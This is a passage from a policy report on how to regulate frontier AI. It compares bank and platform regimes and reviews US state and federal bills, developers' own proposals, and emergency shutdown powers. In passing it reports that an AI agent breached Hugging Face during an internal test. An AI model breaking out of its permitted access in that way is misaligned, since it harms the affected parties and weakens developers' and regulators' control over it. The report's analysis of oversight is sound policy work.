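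These precautions are sensible, but some work poorly in a small industry. A verifier that earns all its income in equal shares from five developers gets 20% from each, so any cap below 20% would force it to find other business. (ARI does say that the cap should suit the size of the market.) Job restrictions are also a greater burden when the same few companies are the main employers in the field, and an expert who gives up the chance of working for them may want a lot of money in return. Rotation makes examiners leave a company just as they begin to understand it.

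The blueprint is a general law with one targeted power. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a single developer's work or recall a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. These limits are much stricter than those on the powers behind the June order against Anthropic.

### Banks and insurers

ARI uses financial regulation as a precedent, as do Ball and Ramakrishnan. The comparison has some merit because a developer's systems are more like a bank's products than like drugs. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. The regulation of large digital platforms is the other obvious precedent, because it is also an attempt by lawmakers to write rules for a few very large companies.

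| Regime | Test | Designation | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US banks | $250 billion in assets | Automatic | Common rules and formulas that give each bank its own capital requirement |
| US financial companies other than banks | Distress or activities that could threaten US financial stability | Two-thirds vote of a council of regulators | Federal Reserve supervision, which can vary by company |
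| EU Digital Markets Act | Size and number of users over three years | European Commission, after hearing any rebuttal | One list for all, with more detailed orders to some |
| UK strategic market status | Substantial and entrenched market power, a strategically significant position, and turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide | Competition and Markets Authority, after an investigation | Written for each company |

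Bank regulation shows that a general rule can fit individual companies without negotiation. The Federal Reserve runs a stress test that estimates the largest banks' losses in a hypothetical recession. The same scenario and method produce a different capital requirement for each bank. Each bank must also write a plan for its own orderly bankruptcy, much as a developer writes its own safety framework. In 2016, regulators rejected five of these plans as not credible. The current state laws don't let officials reject a safety framework as not credible, a gap ARI wants to fill.

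The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 relies on targeted decisions for other financial companies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and, in December 2014, MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. The judge found that the council had assumed the insurer was in distress, although its own guidance required it to assess how likely that was, and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The government later dropped its appeal. The council released GE Capital after it sold much of its business, then released AIG and Prudential, so none of the four remained designated by the end of 2018.

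GE Capital became less dangerous in order to escape designation, which can be read as a success. I think the MetLife judgment offers a more useful lesson for AI. A court asked officials to show how likely the danger was and what it would cost to prevent it. That is difficult for an insurer, and no accepted method exists for a model that might help somebody attack a power grid. A designation power with a similar legal standard could therefore fail on its first use.

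Bank supervision has had mixed results. The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation of the reforms found that the largest banks held much more capital and had less reason to count on a government rescue. But Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was below the $250 billion threshold and faced lighter rules when it collapsed in March 2023. The government still protected all its depositors for fear of a wider panic, even though the bank fell below the threshold meant to identify the most important banks. The Federal Reserve's review counted 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times the average for its peers. Examiners had seen trouble but had not forced the management to fix it, and ARI's standing teams could fail in the same way.

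AI risks also lack a common unit, which bank rules depend on. Regulators can express most of a bank's risks in money and require enough capital to absorb the losses, but nobody knows how to calculate an equivalent requirement for the theft of a model. AI examiners would also have only a few companies and, so far, no catastrophe to learn from, whereas bank examiners had thousands of banks and a long history of failures.

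### Digital platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is one if it passes a size test and a user test:

- at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, with the same service in at least three member states;
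- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, in each of the last three years.

As with the AI Act's compute threshold, a company above the DMA's thresholds can try to rebut the presumption that it is a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate one below the thresholds. The difference is that a company above them has no gatekeeper duties until the Commission designates it. The Commission has little choice when the figures are clear, so the regime is close to generic.

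In September 2023 the European Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, and it added Booking the next year. It accepted arguments that some services, including Gmail and Apple's iMessage, were not important gateways despite their size. ByteDance argued in court that TikTok was a challenger to the established platforms, but lost in July 2024. All gatekeepers have the same duties, such as letting users remove preinstalled apps. Where a duty is too vague, the Commission can specify what one company must do, as it did in 2025 for the way Apple's devices connect with other firms' products.

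The UK's regime, in force since January 2025, is more targeted. The Competition and Markets Authority has up to nine months to investigate whether a company has strategic market status in a particular activity, and then writes conduct requirements for that company alone. In October 2025 it designated Google in search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. In February 2026 it proposed to accept commitments from both companies on their app stores instead of imposing requirements immediately. Designation had led the companies to negotiate, and the result looked much like two bilateral agreements.

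The British regime is too new to judge, and the evidence on the DMA is thin. Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France after Apple had to show users a choice of browsers, though from a small base. In April 2025, more than a year after the duties began, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaching them. The companies have also used their size as leverage. Apple held back several new features from European users and blamed the DMA, which critics saw as pressure on the Commission.

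The comparison with AI is weakest here because both regimes exist to limit market power. A platform with 45 million users has influence because of those users, so counting them measures the problem fairly directly, but a dangerous model may have no users if its developer runs it only internally. A competition regulator also wants more rivals to enter, whereas a safety regulator may find five developers easier to supervise than fifty.

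Timing is another difficulty. The DMA's presumption is based on the previous three years because it concerns companies with a lasting position, but xAI reached the frontier in less than two. A nine-month investigation like Britain's would take longer than Chinese developers have needed, on average, to match the leading American models.

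## Whether targeted measures give way to general rules

Targeted measures may be only a first stage. On this view, a government that knows little about frontier AI makes agreements with a few developers, finds out which safeguards help, and then writes those into a law for all developers. If governments usually work this way, the number of agreements today is poor evidence that they prefer targeted measures, because many of those agreements will later be replaced by general rules.

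Two leading developers describe American policy as moving roughly from targeted measures to general rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the White House commitments, the testing agreements and the state laws as a foundation for Congress to build on, and calls the step from state laws to a federal one "reverse federalism". Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "time to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". Both companies already do much of what such a law would require, so complying would cost them less than it would cost a rival that had made no commitments.

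### Agreements under the threat of a law

Companies need a reason to agree to anything in the first stage, and *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) suggests that the threat of legislation can be one. In its model, a regulator and a polluting company negotiate over how much pollution the company will cut, and both know that the legislature may act if they don't reach an agreement. An agreement can be cheaper than a law because it gives the company more flexibility. With a single company, some agreement always leaves both sides better off, but how much pollution it removes depends on how likely the law is.

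Suppose a law would require a developer to take precautions costing $100 million, while an agreement would allow equally good precautions for $80 million. If the developer thinks the law has a 50% chance of passing, refusing the agreement has an expected cost of $50 million. It will therefore agree to spend up to $50 million, which buys only part of the protection. At a 10% chance, it will spend no more than $10 million. Once the chance reaches 80%, it will accept an agreement as protective as the law. When the law is unlikely to pass, the regulator will also settle for less, because without an agreement it will probably get nothing.

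For much of 2025 and early 2026, the threat in the United States was weak. Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws before dropping it, and the Trump administration set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill with the same compute and revenue figures as California's law. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

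ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over the previous two years, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its safety commitments. The model predicts something like this when the threat fades. However, ARI campaigns for regulation, and competition between developers could also explain this behavior.

The model gives less support to the second stage. In the model, companies accept an agreement because it replaces a law, so they would gain little by agreeing if they expected the law anyway. A successful agreement should then make legislation less likely, the opposite of what the staging view predicts. A company might even promise something modest to make a law look unnecessary.

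Free riding may cause targeted measures to give way to general rules. Segerson and Miceli find that it can make an agreement among several companies less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a joint target to avoid an emissions tax. Some companies still have reason to take part while the rest free-ride. Participants bear costs that their rivals avoid, so they may come to want a law that binds everyone. This could be why AI developers that signed voluntary commitments now publish blueprints for federal legislation, although they may also want one federal law to replace several state ones.

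### From company promises to state laws

The order of events gives the staging view some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. Companies made promises of this kind in Seoul in May 2024. California turned them into law in September 2025, and New York did so that December.

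Lawmakers were less likely to keep duties that companies resisted. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. In July 2025, California lawmakers added to SB 53 a duty to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators also dropped this duty from their bill.

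CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution" rather than to one text leading to the next. The same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on all of these documents between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The companies' commitments may have come before the state laws simply because signing them takes less time than passing a bill.

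There is also little evidence that lawmakers copied what had worked. CSIS cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse. A separate index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Legislatures made safety frameworks compulsory before anyone had shown that the frameworks prevent harm. Lawmakers had mostly learned which duties companies would tolerate, and knowing this helps them pass a bill but doesn't make it effective.

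In two cases the general rule came first. EU legislators put broad duties for the most advanced models into the AI Act, enacted in June 2024, and left the details to a code of practice that companies may choose to sign. The code closely resembles what developers were already doing, but the law preceded it. Illinois lawmakers had passed a requirement for annual outside audits by early June 2026, before the White House Accord included a promise of external auditors that September. The Accord also states that codification may make sense, so its promises could still become federal law.

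### When deals replace a rule

American chip policy moved in the opposite direction, from one rule that sorted every country into a tier to separate deals with a few countries. Federal policy on AI models did much the same. Executive Order 14110 used general compute thresholds, and after its revocation officials relied on testing agreements, requests to developers and the June order against Anthropic. A new president made both changes. Neither case looks like one in which a government gathered information and then wrote what it had learned into a rule.

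President Trump could withdraw both federal rules on his own because they were acts of the executive, whereas a governor who disliked SB 53 or the RAISE Act would need the legislature to repeal it. This helps to explain why the state laws have lasted, but not why the Trump administration preferred deals on chips. It probably did so because it wanted different things from different countries, such as Gulf investment in American data centres. California wanted the same document from every large developer, and many of them had already written one. In the break-even formula, the loss from uniform treatment was large for chips and small for safety frameworks.

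The staging view also tends to treat several governments as one. The White House collected promises from developers in 2023, but the states legislated, and a later White House opposed them. A state cannot restrict exports or offer a developer classified information about threats, so it has less to bargain with and more reason to legislate. If Congress now passed a frontier law based on the Accord, that would be a better example of staging, because the same government would have moved from agreements to a rule.

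Accidents can also prompt legislation without prior agreement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had breached Hugging Face. The bill revived an idea that the states had abandoned as too controversial.

### The federal bills

The broadest federal proposal, the 269-page Great American AI Act, began as a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Mondaq, it mainly targets developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to disclose information about their models and undergo outside audits. The draft would also have blocked, or preempted, state laws on AI development for three years. In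 *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the preemption made it harmful on balance.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of the same framework. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as developers get larger. According to BillTrack50's summary, "large" developers would publish a safety framework and have auditors check each year whether they follow it. For "very large" developers, licensed private organisations would also assess whether the framework is good enough.

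Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, calls it a "targeted approach" that covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's main duties would still pass the new-entrant test.

The three leading developers published their own proposals that June. Anthropic (2026) would combine a compute threshold with a test of revenue or research spending. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision. OpenAI wants CAISI, the federal testing centre, to examine the most capable models before release.

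| Proposal | Who it covers | Main checks and powers |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Audits by licensed private organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Audits and assessments; the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict one developer's model |
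| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in compute and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| Anthropic | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Independent evaluation, and several options for blocking unsafe models |
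| OpenAI | The most capable models, with no figure given | Compulsory government testing, but no power to block release |
| Google | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP until a capability test replaces it | Audits overseen by the new regulator |

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of Google's, but the practical difference is smaller because Anthropic's proposal also requires high revenue or spending. Its lower threshold would mostly add models from companies large enough to have bigger models too. An efficient developer with a dangerous model and little money would escape every compute or revenue test in the table. Google wants a capability standard to replace compute thresholds promptly, and Anthropic thinks one may make sense over time.

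The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars at American cloud prices. Unlike a fixed number of operations, this threshold rises automatically as chips improve. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, $100 million would have paid for a training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the same sum now buys nearly 3 × 10²⁶.

The proposals also protect the interests of the companies that wrote them. OpenAI's proposal would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it, which gives developers little reason to help an underfunded tester finish. Google would put industry representatives on the regulator's board and keep audit reports confidential. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker,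 2026), although the proposal is modeled partly on bodies that write binding rules for their members.

The idea of an industry-funded regulator has support beyond Google's policy staff. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed one in July, based on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Such a regulator could turn company practice into binding standards without going back to Congress each time, but it would be funded by the companies whose practices it judges.

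### Targeted powers inside general laws

The FRONTIER Act would keep a targeted power alongside its general duties. The Commerce Secretary could stop one developer from training, releasing or even internally using a model after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order earlier, based on a preliminary determination (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

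According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, a provisional order would last about 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals possible. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered them entirely before the secretary had to make a final finding.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security act only after an incident, and its definitions leave gaps. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. A newly released system has earned nothing in the previous year, so the Act's revenue test might also exclude it during its most uncertain months, unless regulators counted it as a version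 of an older one.

Anthropic's framework, published three months after the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, addresses abuse of such powers more fully. Its possible safeguards include requiring an agency to sue before it restricts a model, or allowing it to act only on violations listed in law. Another is to require officials to hold equally capable models to the same standard and forbid them to favour or disadvantage a developer for unrelated reasons. Courts could enforce this more easily if the agency had to publish its test results, because judges could then compare them.

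These proposals fit a modified version of the staging view. Officials would still single out companies in an emergency, but the general law would limit when they could do so and for how long. The June order may have inspired the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which came later, but the connection is uncertain because the Act's sponsors had released their wider draft eight days before the order.

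### After the November elections

None of these federal bills had become law by late November 2026, as Tam notes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January. Obernolte hopes to pass his summer bill before then, according to the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti*, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed by then too.

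The elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They are still developing their plans for frontier AI. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte. Lieu, elected by House Democrats to their fourth-ranking post, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. His bill would also let states set stricter rules.

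Others want much stricter rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. These would be general rules that companies had not already promised to follow. The law firm expects bipartisan interest in several areas but says the scope and timing of any new laws are uncertain under divided government.

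If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to reach those totals. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the elections have made a law more likely but not certain. Developers therefore still have a reason to offer voluntary agreements, and officials can reasonably ask for more in return than they could a year ago.

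The new majority can investigate companies without the president's signature. Democrats and their allies have signalled that they will examine Nvidia, the administration's chip approvals and how AI developers disclose safety incidents. A majority that wants general rules may therefore begin by investigating particular companies. State governments have more freedom to legislate. Democrats took full control of six more of them in November, and under Trahan's outline a federal law would not override any stricter frontier AI laws they passed.
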